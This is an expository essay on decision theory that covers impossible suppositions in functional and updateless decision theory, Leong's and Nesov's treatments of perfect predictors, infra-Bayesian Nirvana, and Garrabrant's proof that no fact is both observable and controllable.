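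Another safeguard is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately. An agent with consistent axioms will never find such a proof, because performing the act would make the proof's conclusion false.

This rule blocks the argument for S. From S and the code of the world, the agent could prove that taking the 10 yields both nothing and $10, and hence that it won't take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10. So it is no longer true that if S is provable, the agent takes the 5.

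The rule creates a different problem called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge and get $10, or stay where it is and get nothing. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses *and* the agent's axioms are inconsistent. Since the axioms are presumably consistent, the agent should cross. But suppose it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then prefer to stay, and would cross only if it had also proved that it wouldn't cross. If it did cross, it would have proved something false about its own behaviour, so its axioms would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays where it is.

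Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. An evidential decision theorist who is almost certain that she will take the $1 reasons that if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has probably struck her and she will lose $900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. As in the 5-and-10 problem, an expectation about her own choice makes the better option look worse.

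### Functional decision theory and impossible suppositions

Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, *functional decision theory*, does not derive the consequences of an act from a prediction that the agent won't perform it. The agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma computes the same function, the agent supposes that both of them cooperate or that both defect. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so it cooperates. In formal terms, the theory recommends the act *a* that maximises

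E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

Here E(V) is expected utility, P is the agent's probabilities, x is its observations, and G is a network showing what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable for the output of the agent's decision procedure, and "do" is Pearl's operator for setting a variable directly. A causal decision theorist would instead set the variable for the physical act.

In a causal network, we can set the sunshine variable because a sunny Wednesday is possible. But it is mathematically impossible for the agent's function to give a different output than it does, so functional decision theory relies on *counterpossibles*, conditionals whose "if" clause is logically or mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

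The standard test for conditionals looks at the closest possible worlds where the "if" clause is true. When the clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true by default. For an agent whose program rules out returning "two boxes", the conditional "If my function returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" is true, but so is "If my function returned 'two boxes', box B would contain a million". The agent can't use this test to compare its options, because every claim about the unchosen ones is true.

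Some counterpossibles seem informative. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Many computer scientists expect it to be false, but we can still work out that internet encryption would fail if it were true. This conclusion would seem just as reasonable after somebody proved that P and NP are different.

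Some philosophers handle such examples by adding *impossible worlds*, in which logical or mathematical falsehoods are true. We could then look for the closest impossible world where the function returns "two boxes". If the predictor has still examined the function correctly in that world, box B is empty there, so the claim that it contains a million is false.

An impossible world can't contain everything that follows logically from what is true in it, or every statement would be true there, so we have to decide which consequences to keep. For example, if a program's final output changes, we have to decide whether one of the steps that led to it also changes, and whether the multiplication rule it used changes everywhere or only inside this program. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty when they ask which laws of logic the agent would violate and how this would affect other algorithms.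 Adding impossible worlds allows some counterpossibles to be false, but doesn't determine which ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't solve this problem either. They would like an operator that changes the agent's probabilities to fit the supposition that a mathematical sentence is true, but they don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a network of the relevant dependencies. Soares and Fallenstein explain that such a network is hard to build because it would have to represent the agent's algorithm even where it is disguised or written in another programming language, and also cover opponents who base their choices on an imperfect model of the agent.

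Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either this supposition or its opposite is probably contradictory. The comparison is more helpful for an agent that doesn't yet know its own output than for one that has worked out that its function returns "one box", because a mathematician who has proved a theorem usually supposes it false only to derive a contradiction.

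Kocurek is more optimistic, and describes several accounts of counterpossibles. Some extend causal networks to include mathematical facts. On the account he helped develop, supposing something impossible means considering a different interpretation of the words we use to state it. To evaluate a counterpossible, we look for reasonable interpretations that make the "if" clause true and check whether they also make the rest true. He accepts that this isn't a complete theory, because context determines which interpretations are reasonable.

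### Schwarz's criticism

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doubts that the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. Instead of supposing that a mathematical function gives a different output, the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This is possible, since some agents do take one box.

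Kocurek similarly suggests that "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer either to the function the agent actually uses or to whichever function it uses in the world we are considering, much as "the president" can refer to a particular person or to whoever holds the office. On the second reading, "the agent's decision algorithm returns 'one box'" could be true without any mathematical fact being different. Kocurek argues that functional decision theory would still recommend one-boxing on this reading, which he thinks suits most people, since they don't know which algorithm they use. The impossible supposition matters for an agent that is certain which function it uses and would remain certain whatever the function returned.

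Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant of this idea in which the agent asks what would happen if it used another decision function. They object that it must also imagine the predictor responding as though the agent's *actual* function had behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition. The agent doesn't seem to need that supposition in Newcomb's problem, because if it had always used another function, a competent predictor would have examined that one. The objection is stronger for two players in the prisoner's dilemma who happen to use the same function but have never been in contact. If one had used another function, the other might have carried on as before, so imagining another function gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

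One of Schwarz's three objections to the impossible version is based on proofs by contradiction. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory uses the same kind of supposition, the agent must accept that if it took both boxes, box B would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square.

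He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the usual rules. While the agent supposes that its function gives another output, it presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function does not give that output. The agent would then be certain of some facts while rejecting something that follows from them, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. Kocurek replies that we should distinguish the agent's use of words such as "not" from our own. An agent may accept "A and not-A" in its own language, while the probabilities we use to describe the agent still add up correctly. This may keep the mathematics consistent, but it doesn't give the agent a probability that box B is full.

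Schwarz's remaining objection is that a function gives outputs for many problems, so if we suppose that it answers one of them differently, we also have to decide whether its other answers change. If they do, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated situation.

Schwarz's example *Procreation* shows how far the effects of such a supposition can extend. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. Since he would rather be miserable than not exist, the theory recommends having children, even though his decision can't affect whether he was born. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision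 Theory* accepts this recommendation because agents who have children in this situation do best on average. But the commenter is measuring success across everyone who might have existed, while Schwarz is asking what is best for the man who already exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theory also relies on impossible suppositions, because a causal decision theorist imagines her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies that causal decision theory requires this, arguing that when we imagine her taking one box, we can also imagine that her decision function returned "one box". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* agrees with Schwarz, arguing that causal decision theory never has to suppose that the initial conditions determine one act while the agent performs another.

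Schwarz's reply is convincing if we describe the agent as a person or a machine, whose decision procedure could have been different. Lewis's account then requires a small miracle, but no contradiction. The reply is less convincing for an agent that insists on holding its program fixed, because no miracle can change what a program returns when a machine runs it correctly.

### Avoiding the impossible supposition

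Imagine a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then turns left. Later it runs a copy of the code and finds that A always turns left after the same observations. It still thinks it could have turned right. But if its code is held fixed, a world in which it turned right seems to be one in which A both does and does not turn right. We can avoid such worlds in at least two ways.

One answer is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had turned right. Before the robot acted, it didn't know which way it would turn, so it could consider "if I turn left, I reach the charger" and "if I turn right, I reach the stairs". Once it knows that it turned left, the second conditional is true only because its "if" clause is false. This is close to what the proof-searching agent does.

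On this view, which alternatives exist depends on the observer. An observer with a faster computer might know in advance that the robot will turn left, so for that observer the robot has only one option. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another has chosen well. And because this view uses the conditionals of elementary logic, the agent still needs protection against the 5-and-10 problem.

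The other way is to let the source code depend on the policy. A program can implement only one policy, so if the robot had followed a policy of turning right after reading code A, it would have had, and read, different code. The supposition "I read code A and turned right" is therefore inconsistent, and we should replace it with one in which the robot has different code from the start. The robot can then consider turning right despite a proof that code A turns left, because it does not assume that it would still have code A if it turned right.

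This approach keeps every imagined world consistent, but what the robot reads in the morning depends on what it would do in the afternoon. If it acted differently, the programmers would have written something else, so earlier events would have been different too. We then have to decide how far back the differences go, much as Lewis and Dorr had to decide whether to change the laws of nature or the beginning of the universe.

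The changes may also make the imagined world a poor guide to the real one. Suppose a robot has faced the same junction a hundred times and learned that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it imagines having code that would make it go right even after those hundred experiences. Programmers who would write such code might live in a different world, perhaps one where going right usually pays $100. If the robot bases its decision on that world, it will go right and get $5 instead of $10.

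A defender can answer that it is even stranger to suppose that a program designed to maximise its winnings goes right when left pays more. That is a good reason to imagine different code, but it doesn't determine which code the robot should imagine. Chris Leong suggests another option, which is to erase some of what the agent knows about itself until the supposition is consistent.

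## What does a policy say about situations that it prevents?

Leong suggests erasing some of the agent's knowledge, which is one of several ways to make sense of a policy such as "if in town, don't pay". A driver who is never wrong leaves behind every hitchhiker with this policy because they wouldn't pay in town, so they never get there. To judge whether the policy is good, or even to say what the driver is predicting, we need a way to describe an event that the story rules out.

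### Why every answer becomes provable

Suppose a hitchhiker who never pays is standing in town. The story then commits us to four statements:

1. He is in town.
2. The driver brings people to town only if she predicts that they will pay.
3. Her predictions are always right.
4. He does not pay.

Statements 1 to 3 imply that he pays, which contradicts statement 4. From this contradiction, we can prove anything in two steps. He pays, so either he pays or refusing is wise. But he does not pay, so refusing must be wise. The same proof would work if we replaced "refusing is wise" with "refusing is foolish" or "the moon is a melon".

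The driver has the same problem when she decides whom to pick up. If she supposes that this hitchhiker is in town and reasons from the facts of the story, she can prove both that he would pay and that he wouldn't. Yet we are confident that she would leave him behind, so we must have some other way of working out what he would do.

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong considers a driver who picks up only hitchhikers for whom being in town would be logically coherent. But Leong can't see what it would mean, in concrete terms, for a hitchhiker's being there to be incoherent. A commitment not to pay in an impossible situation seems empty, and a commitment to make the situation impossible is no clearer. Leong adds that all contradictory situations are logically equivalent, so an agent that responded only to the logical content of its situation would have to respond to all of them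 in the same way, whether they involved a town or a box of money.

### A driver who is almost never wrong

The contradiction disappears in Leong's variant, where the driver picks up everybody one time in 10,000 and judges perfectly otherwise. Leong assigns a utility of −1,000,000 to being left in the desert and −50 to paying. A hitchhiker who never pays is left behind 9,999 times in 10,000, so his policy has an expected utility of −999,900, compared with −50 for "always pay". "Never pay" now has an ordinary meaning, because it describes what the hitchhiker does on the rare occasions when he reaches town.

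The same answer can fail for a perfect driver because, as Leong points out, an agent may want to treat the two drivers differently. Suppose a hitchhiker's policy is to pay perfect drivers and refuse to pay fallible ones. If a perfect driver predicts his behaviour by asking what he would do after a ride with a fallible driver, she will leave him behind even though he would have paid her. His policy isn't absurd, because a hitchhiker who refuses to pay can coherently think that he is the one in 10,000 whom a fallible driver picked up by mistake, but he can't think that a perfect driver made that mistake.

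Evidential decision theory also treats the two cases differently. Schwarz notes that it recommends taking both boxes when both are transparent. An agent who sees the million is certain it is there, so taking both boxes scores $1,001,000 and taking only B scores $1,000,000. But if the predictor is perfect, "I see a full box and take both" has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* therefore calls the theory ill-posed in such cases. The theory gives definite advice at every error rate except zero.

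In practice, nobody could be sure that a driver predicts perfectly. A driver who is right 99.31% of the time has about an even chance of making 100 correct predictions in a row. An actual hitchhiker could therefore realistically assume a small error rate, but that assumption doesn't explain what the original story means.

### What the hitchhiker would do with an impossible input

Leong's solution is to ask how the hitchhiker would respond to an *input* that represents being in town. That input can exist even if the situation it describes is impossible. For example, no legal chess game can reach a position with nine white pawns, but someone can still type one into a chess program. The program will return a move, display an error or crash, and each of these responses is a fact about the program.

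Leong later gave another example, a list that records a mouse as alive and a cat as both alive and dead. If we read the list as a set of logical statements, it proves that the mouse is dead, because the contradiction about the cat implies every statement. But a computer that looks up the mouse in the list gets "alive".

His model of the hitchhiker begins with three descriptions of the world, each of which leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions.

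| Number | What the hitchhiker has observed | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | he is in the desert with the driver | what she predicts |
| 2 | he was in the desert and is now in town | whether he pays |
| 3 | he was in the desert and is still there | nothing |

A fixed procedure converts the hitchhiker's observations into one of these numbers, and his decision rule converts the number into an act. Leong compares two rules, Always Pay and Never Pay. To find out what Never Pay would do in town, we take these steps:

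1. Find a hitchhiker who could be in town without contradiction, such as one who follows Always Pay, and list what he would observe there.
2. Convert those observations into a number, which is 2.
3. Give the number 2 to Never Pay, which returns "don't pay".

Leong defines the perfect driver's prediction as the result of this procedure. The outcomes follow.

| Decision rule | Response to input 2 | Driver's prediction | Where the hitchhiker ends up | Utility |
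|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Pay | pay | he would pay | town | −50 |
| Never Pay | don't pay | he wouldn't pay | desert | −1,000,000 |

Always Pay is better by 999,950. Both rules have an input that they should never receive. For example, a perfect driver would never leave an Always Pay follower in the desert. If that follower did find himself there, he could conclude that his model of the world was wrong.

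On this account, "I won't pay in town" has definite content even if the speaker can never get to town. It describes how he would respond to certain observations, and a driver who understood his brain well enough could check whether it is true. Leong also includes the rules of the story among the observations, as if an oracle had told the hitchhiker about them. A driver can therefore correctly predict what someone who pays only perfect drivers would do, because the input includes which kind of driver the hitchhiker has met.

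A commenter on Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out a limitation: an agent may learn that it can't be in a certain situation by reasoning accurately about what it will do, rather than by observing anything. It is less clear how a predictor could feed the agent a false version of its own reasoning.

### Updateless decision theory

After publishing his model, Leong realised that *updateless decision theory* already uses something very similar. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this theory on LessWrong in 2009. In most decision theories, an agent uses its observations to rule out possibilities, then compares its acts in the possibilities that remain. An updateless agent keeps all the possibilities, treats the observation as an input, and asks which response to that input would have the best results overall. In a version that Dai published in 2010, the agent chooses all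 its responses together as a policy, which is a single map from inputs to outputs.

In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent who updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies' expected values before the toss. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays.

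In the hitchhiker case, the map that sends "in town" to "pay" leads to a utility of −50, and the map that sends it to "don't pay" leads to −1,000,000. An updateless hitchhiker chooses the first map and pays when he arrives. With transparent boxes, the two maps that send "B is full" to "take only B" yield $1,000,000, and the other two yield at most $1,000. An updateless agent therefore takes only B and leaves the $1,000, even though it can see that B is full.

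Many people find that last step hard to accept, because the hitchhiker is already in town and paying the $50 no longer gets him anything. But Schwarz reports that many of his one-boxing students accepted that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes. They argued from the benefits of committing to one-boxing, which is an argument about policies rather than about what an act achieves once the box is full.

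The commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* defends the updateless choice with another example. A predictor serves you a meal only if she predicts that you will eat it. If you dislike pudding, you should be someone who would refuse it, even though anyone who is served pudding will eat it. The commenter thinks a decision theory should get credit for keeping agents out of bad situations, whereas critics judge it only by its advice to an agent already in one. If the driver's predictions can be wrong, the critics can point to a hitchhiker who reached town, refused to pay and is $50 better off. If the driver predicts perfectly, no such hitchhiker exists, so their case depends on what would have happened if a hitchhiker who pays had refused.

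Leong and Dai differ in how they represent the consequences of a response. Dai's agent has what he calls a mathematical intuition, which takes an input and a possible output and assigns probabilities to the ways the world might unfold. Leong's procedure converts inputs into descriptions of the world, but only for situations that some agent could be in. Leong thinks this makes it easier to see that an updateless agent's map includes responses to observations it could never make.

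Vladimir Nesov, who regularly discusses decision theory on LessWrong, objected in the comments to Leong's claim that it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation. He argued that we can reason about such a situation if we can find out how the agent responds to an input that represents it. Nesov also denied that an agent can infer that its situation is possible from the fact that it is in it. For example, a driver may decide whether to rescue a hitchhiker from the desert by working out whether he would pay her once in town. The hitchhiker in her calculation may have no evidence that his situation is impossible. If he concludes that he must really be in town, and so has nothing to gain by paying, the driver will leave the real hitchhiker in the desert.

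Nesov prefers to remove the hitchhiker's decision from the description of the world wherever it appears, including in the driver's prediction. This leaves gaps in the description, which we can fill with "pay" or with "don't pay". Neither produces a contradiction, because the description no longer specifies what kind of person the hitchhiker is. The difficulty is finding every copy of the decision and removing nothing else. If the agent's decision is "no", a careless search could treat every "no" written anywhere as a copy of that decision.

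Leong replied that we still have to say which real hitchhikers correspond to filling the gaps with "don't pay". We can't identify them by what they do in town, since they never get there. He also noted that only some agents can reason about contradictory situations, whereas every real agent responds to an input in some way, even if only by doing nothing or crashing. The hitchhiker should pay under both methods, but Leong's has the advantage of explaining what the driver would have to examine to make her prediction.

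### Erasing what the agent knows

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong distinguishes two ways of imagining that an agent acted differently. A *decision counterfactual* changes only the act. If you defect in a prisoner's dilemma, we imagine that until the moment of choice you were the kind of person who defects, and that you then magically cooperated. A *raw counterfactual* is consistent throughout, so if we imagine that you cooperated, we also imagine that you were already someone who was going to cooperate.

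Decision counterfactuals save us from having to imagine a different past, and they usually give the same answer. When I decide whether to turn left, it rarely matters what earlier differences would have made me do so. In Newcomb's problem it does matter, because the predictor examined my earlier self. Leong thinks we should use raw counterfactuals in such cases. They include a world where I take one box and find $1,000,000, and a world where I take both and find $1,000 in total.

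Sometimes the description of a problem allows only one raw counterfactual, as when the predictor is perfect and you can see that the box is full. Leong proposes *erasing* information until more than one consistent world remains. In this case, we erase what the agent will do and the fact that the box is full. We can then compare agents who would take only B if it were full, who see the million and receive it, with agents who would take both, who see an empty box and can get only $1,000. The comparison favours one-boxing. Similarly, if we erase the fact that the hitchhiker is in town, we can compare someone who pays (a utility of −50) with someone who stays in the desert (−1,000,000).

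Erasure still relies on the method based on inputs. We need to know what the predictor would predict about an agent who would take both boxes, even though that agent can never see box B full. Leong defines this prediction by the agent's response to the input "B is full", so a commitment about an impossible situation is still defined by how the agent responds to an input.

It can be hard to decide how much to erase. Leong imagines that one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers will choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent makes decisions, some one-boxers will win more than others, so "one-boxing" has no single value. If we keep the fact that the agent always maximises its winnings, we may be left with only one possible choice. He solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy that takes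 only box B when it is full wins $1,002,000, and the best policy that would take both boxes wins $10,001,000, so here the agent should be a two-boxer.

The commenter on Leong's post objected that there are many ways to forget things, and that Leong gives no general rule for choosing between them. An agent that has to choose for itself can't rely on an outside theorist to tell it what to forget. Leong answered that his proposal was preliminary, but that a rule for what to erase would give us consistent alternatives without further work. Most of the difficulty, however, is in finding that rule. In the examples, we know what to erase because we already know which alternatives we want to compare.

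By November 2019, Leong himself admits in *Open Box Newcomb's Problem and the Limitations of the Erasure Framing* that it always felt shaky to make the agent forget that it had seen a full box. He now prefers to relax the assumption that the agent sees a full box, replacing "you see a full box" with "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". A two-boxer satisfies the new description if the simulated two-boxer sees a full box and the real one sees an empty box.

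A commenter sent Leong a short program in which this happens without inconsistency. Leong replied that a valid program doesn't show that we have represented the problem correctly. In the usual statement of the problem, *you* see the full box, and he argued that a simulation that makes the same decisions needn't be you, since it might share nothing else with you. The commenter answered that there is no sharp line between an agent and a simulation of it.

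That dispute matters because an agent who might be the simulation has another reason to take one box. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you are the simulated agent, and you care about how much money the real one gets. By taking only B, you give up a 50% chance of an extra $1,000 in return for a 50% chance of causing the predictor to fill B. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* suggests that this uncertainty could allow evidential decision theorists to succeed. But the uncertainty won't help against a predictor who works out what you will do without simulating you, which Leong thinks is possible.

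He also concluded that we can't prove mathematically which assumption to relax, because the original problem is ambiguous. *Counterfactuals as a Matter of Social Convention* compares two descriptions of a full box. The first is only that the box holds $1 million. The second is that the box holds either nothing or $1 million, and that this time it holds the million. The second description suggests that the contents could have been different. If we can already tell from the wording which facts can vary, erasing information may be unnecessary.

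### Ignoring worlds where the prediction is wrong

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how an agent can learn and decide when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each complete hypothesis, but an agent may be unable to fully model a world that contains it. Kosoy told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that an agent that tried to model itself perfectly would enter an infinite loop. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be a *set* of probability distributions, which describes some features of the world and leaves others open. The agent scores each policy by its worst expected result across the set, as though an opponent called Murphy chose the distribution.

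*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* represents a perfect predictor with a separate environment for each policy she might predict. These environments would also allow her to be wrong, so the theory adds a rule that if the agent ever acts differently from the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. The following table shows the result for Newcomb's problem with an opaque box.

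| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never chooses an environment that leads to Nirvana. The agent can therefore ignore wrong predictions and take one box. The infinite reward's only effect is to remove two cells from the table.

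We could have crossed out these cells ourselves, as Sandgren and Williamson do with payoffs that would require breaking the laws of nature. Critics say the device only returns an answer that somebody has already built into the problem. In the opaque-box case, the result is the same as for an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to wrong predictions. But the theories differ in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* describes another advantage, which is that the theory can be run as code in an agent that learns from experience.

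That post lets the probabilities of all outcomes add up to less than 1, and interprets the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent tries to minimise its expected loss, and the best possible outcome has a loss of 0. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts the same as the best outcome. Murphy therefore avoids contradictions for the same reason that he avoids Nirvana, although the post doesn't mention Nirvana.

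The device works well for the diner who dislikes pudding. If the predictor wrongly expects her to eat it, she is served pudding, refuses it and goes to Nirvana. Murphy won't allow this, so he makes the predictor expect a refusal, and the diner never sees the pudding. Her commitment to refuse has content because refusing would expose a wrong prediction.

If the driver wrongly predicts that the hitchhiker won't pay, however, she leaves him in the desert, where he has no chance to prove her wrong by paying.

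| | Prediction: he would pay | Prediction: he wouldn't pay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Pay | −50 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Never Pay | Nirvana | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

The two policies have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer paying. Kosoy and Appel identify this as a general pattern: perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent has to make a good situation slightly worse to get into it at all, and a false prediction keeps the agent out.

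Transparent boxes follow the same pattern when the predictor's decision depends on what the agent would do with a full box.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Payoff with a perfect predictor | Worst case for the infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take B only | take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both | take B only | $0 | $0 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

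The agent learns to expect an empty box and to take both boxes when it sees one. It is then indifferent about what to do with a full box, although that choice makes a difference of $999,000. The fuzzy infra-Bayesian analysis calls the condition that fails here *pseudocausality*. Roughly, a problem is pseudocausal if an agent that departs from the best policy only in situations it never encounters does no worse than that policy. An agent that always takes both boxes sees only empty ones, and there it acts exactly like an agent with the second policy in the table. Yet it wins $1,000, while the agent with the second policy wins $1,000,000.

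A small error rate helps here too. Suppose the predictor sometimes fills box B for an agent she expects to take both boxes. If that expectation is false, the agent will eventually see box B full, take only that box and prove her wrong. If Nirvana gives infinite reward, any chance of this makes Murphy avoid the false prediction. If a contradiction counts only as the best ordinary outcome, this works only if the agent faces the problem repeatedly. When the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that a false prediction is not exposed in 300 rounds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Over enough rounds, one-boxing with a full box becomes the better policy.

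Kosoy and Appel can also handle the perfect case by giving some visits to Nirvana an infinitesimal probability, one greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Even that chance of an infinite reward deters Murphy. He can no longer leave a hitchhiker in the desert if the hitchhiker would pay in town, because there would be an infinitesimal chance of the hitchhiker reaching town, paying and proving the driver wrong. "I will pay in town" and "I won't pay" then have different consequences, but only because the theory again allows for a driver who might be mistaken.

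## Can an agent follow a rule that falsifies its own condition?

The lamp rule is "have the lamp on tonight if and only if it is off tonight". Its condition is about what the agent is deciding, so the method that makes sense of the hitchhiker's policy, "if in town, don't pay", doesn't help here. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames includes a general proof that no agent can follow rules of this kind. But the proof starts from a list of what the agent could do, so we still have to ask how much we can learn from it about what belongs on that list.

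### Choices, environments and worlds

A *Cartesian frame* is the generalised payoff table described earlier, with a row for each of the agent's choices, a column for each way the environment could be, and a possible world in each cell. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) takes the agent's ability to "freely choose" a row as basic, and doesn't try to say which row the agent will pick or should pick. A row can stand for a single act or a whole policy. Savage's contradictory acts cannot appear in the table because every cell contains a possible world.

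This is the frame of a walker who knows nothing about the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave the umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant represents a fact as the set S of possible worlds where it holds. If a·e is the world that results from choice a in environment e, then:

- S is *ensurable* if, for some choice a, the world a·e is in S for every e.
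- S is *preventable* if, for some choice a, the world a·e is outside S for every e.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

The walker controls whether she has an umbrella. She can stay dry by taking it, but she can't ensure that she gets wet, because the sun may shine. So she doesn't control whether she gets wet.

Garrabrant defines observation by what an agent can do with a fact, and not by what it perceives. Take any two choices, a₀ and a₁. Another choice, a, *implements* the conditional policy "if S, act as a₀; otherwise, act as a₁" if two things are true in every environment e:

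- if a·e is in S, then a·e is the same world as a₀·e
- if a·e is outside S, then a·e is the same world as a₁·e

S is *observable* if the agent has a choice that implements this policy for every pair a₀ and a₁.

The walker can't observe whether it rains, because neither of her rows is "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it". A reliable forecast adds that row and its reverse, which makes the rain observable and also lets her control whether her umbrella matches the weather.

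Nothing in the frame determines which rows are simple acts and which are complicated policies built out of them. We could call the old rows simple and the new rows complicated, but Garrabrant points out that we could equally treat "match the weather" and "don't match it" as the simple choices. Always taking the umbrella would then be the complicated policy, because it means matching the weather when it rains and not matching it when the sun shines.

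### The lamp

The frame for the lamp has one environment and two choices.

| | The only environment |
|---|---|
| Choose "on" | the lamp is on |
| Choose "off" | the lamp is off |

In this frame, the lamp rule becomes "if the lamp is on, act as 'off'; if it is off, act as 'on'". Whichever option the agent chooses, the rule requires the world that the other option leads to, so neither choice implements the rule.

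We can check the other rules of the same form in the same way.

| If the lamp is on | If the lamp is off | Choices that implement the rule |
|---|---|---|
| act as "off" | act as "on" | none |
| act as "on" | act as "off" | both |
| act as "on" | act as "on" | "on" |
| act as "off" | act as "off" | "off" |

The rule in the first row resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If the liar is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. The rule in the second row resembles the truth-teller, "This sentence is true". We can call the truth-teller true or call it false without contradiction, but we have no way to decide which it is.

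But the lamp rule is less puzzling than the liar. The liar seems to be a meaningful sentence, and we expect a meaningful sentence to be either true or false. We have no similar reason to expect that, for every rule we can write down, somebody follows it. The lamp rule is more like the village barber who shaves all the men in the village who don't shave themselves, and no others. If the barber is a man who lives in the village, he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. So there is no such barber, and we can likewise conclude that nobody follows the lamp rule.

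The truth-teller rule poses another problem for decision theory, because it has no single value. If light is worth 10 to the agent and darkness is worth 0, an agent that follows the rule may end up with either. Advising the agent to follow the rule therefore gives it no guidance on which to choose.

### Why no fact is both observable and controllable

The lamp is an instance of the theorem that no fact is both observable and controllable in a frame with at least one environment. Garrabrant proves this by showing that if a fact S is observable, each column of the table lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

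1. Suppose that S is observable, but that in some environment e, choice a₀ leads to a world outside S and choice a₁ leads to a world inside S.
2. Since S is observable, the agent has a choice a that implements "if S, act as a₀; otherwise, act as a₁".
3. If a·e is inside S, it is the same world as a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it is the same world as a₁·e, which is inside S. Both are contradictions, so no column can be mixed.
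4. Now suppose that S is also controllable. Then one choice leads to a world inside S in every environment, and another leads to a world outside S in every environment.
5. If there is at least one environment, its column is therefore mixed, which contradicts step 3.

Steps 1 to 3 repeat the argument about the lamp within a single column. The theorem excludes frames with no environments because they have no columns, so any condition about "every environment" holds trivially.

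Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, gives a second proof that may be easier to picture. He shows that an agent can observe S exactly when we can split it into two agents. One is guaranteed that S is true when it decides what to do, the other is guaranteed that S is false, and the environment determines which one acts. The walker with a forecast splits into a walker for rainy days and one for sunny days.

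If the original agent could also ensure S, the choice that ensures it would have to make S true even where the second agent acts. But S is false in those environments, so there can't be any environments where the second agent acts. By the same reasoning, if the original agent could prevent S, there would be no environments where the first agent acts. An agent that could both ensure and prevent S would therefore have no environments.

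This proof also shows that if an agent can both observe and ensure a fact, the fact holds in every world in the table. If the walker could observe whether it rains and could also ensure rain, it would rain in every world in the table.

Some facts are neither observable nor controllable, such as whether the first walker gets wet. She doesn't control it, because the sun may shine, and she can't observe it, because in the rain it depends on whether she takes her umbrella.

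### A missing choice and an impossible one

The walker without a forecast and the agent with the lamp both fail to implement a conditional policy, but for different reasons. The walker only lacks a row, which a forecast would add, whereas Garrabrant writes that the lamp rule is "impossible to implement even in principle".

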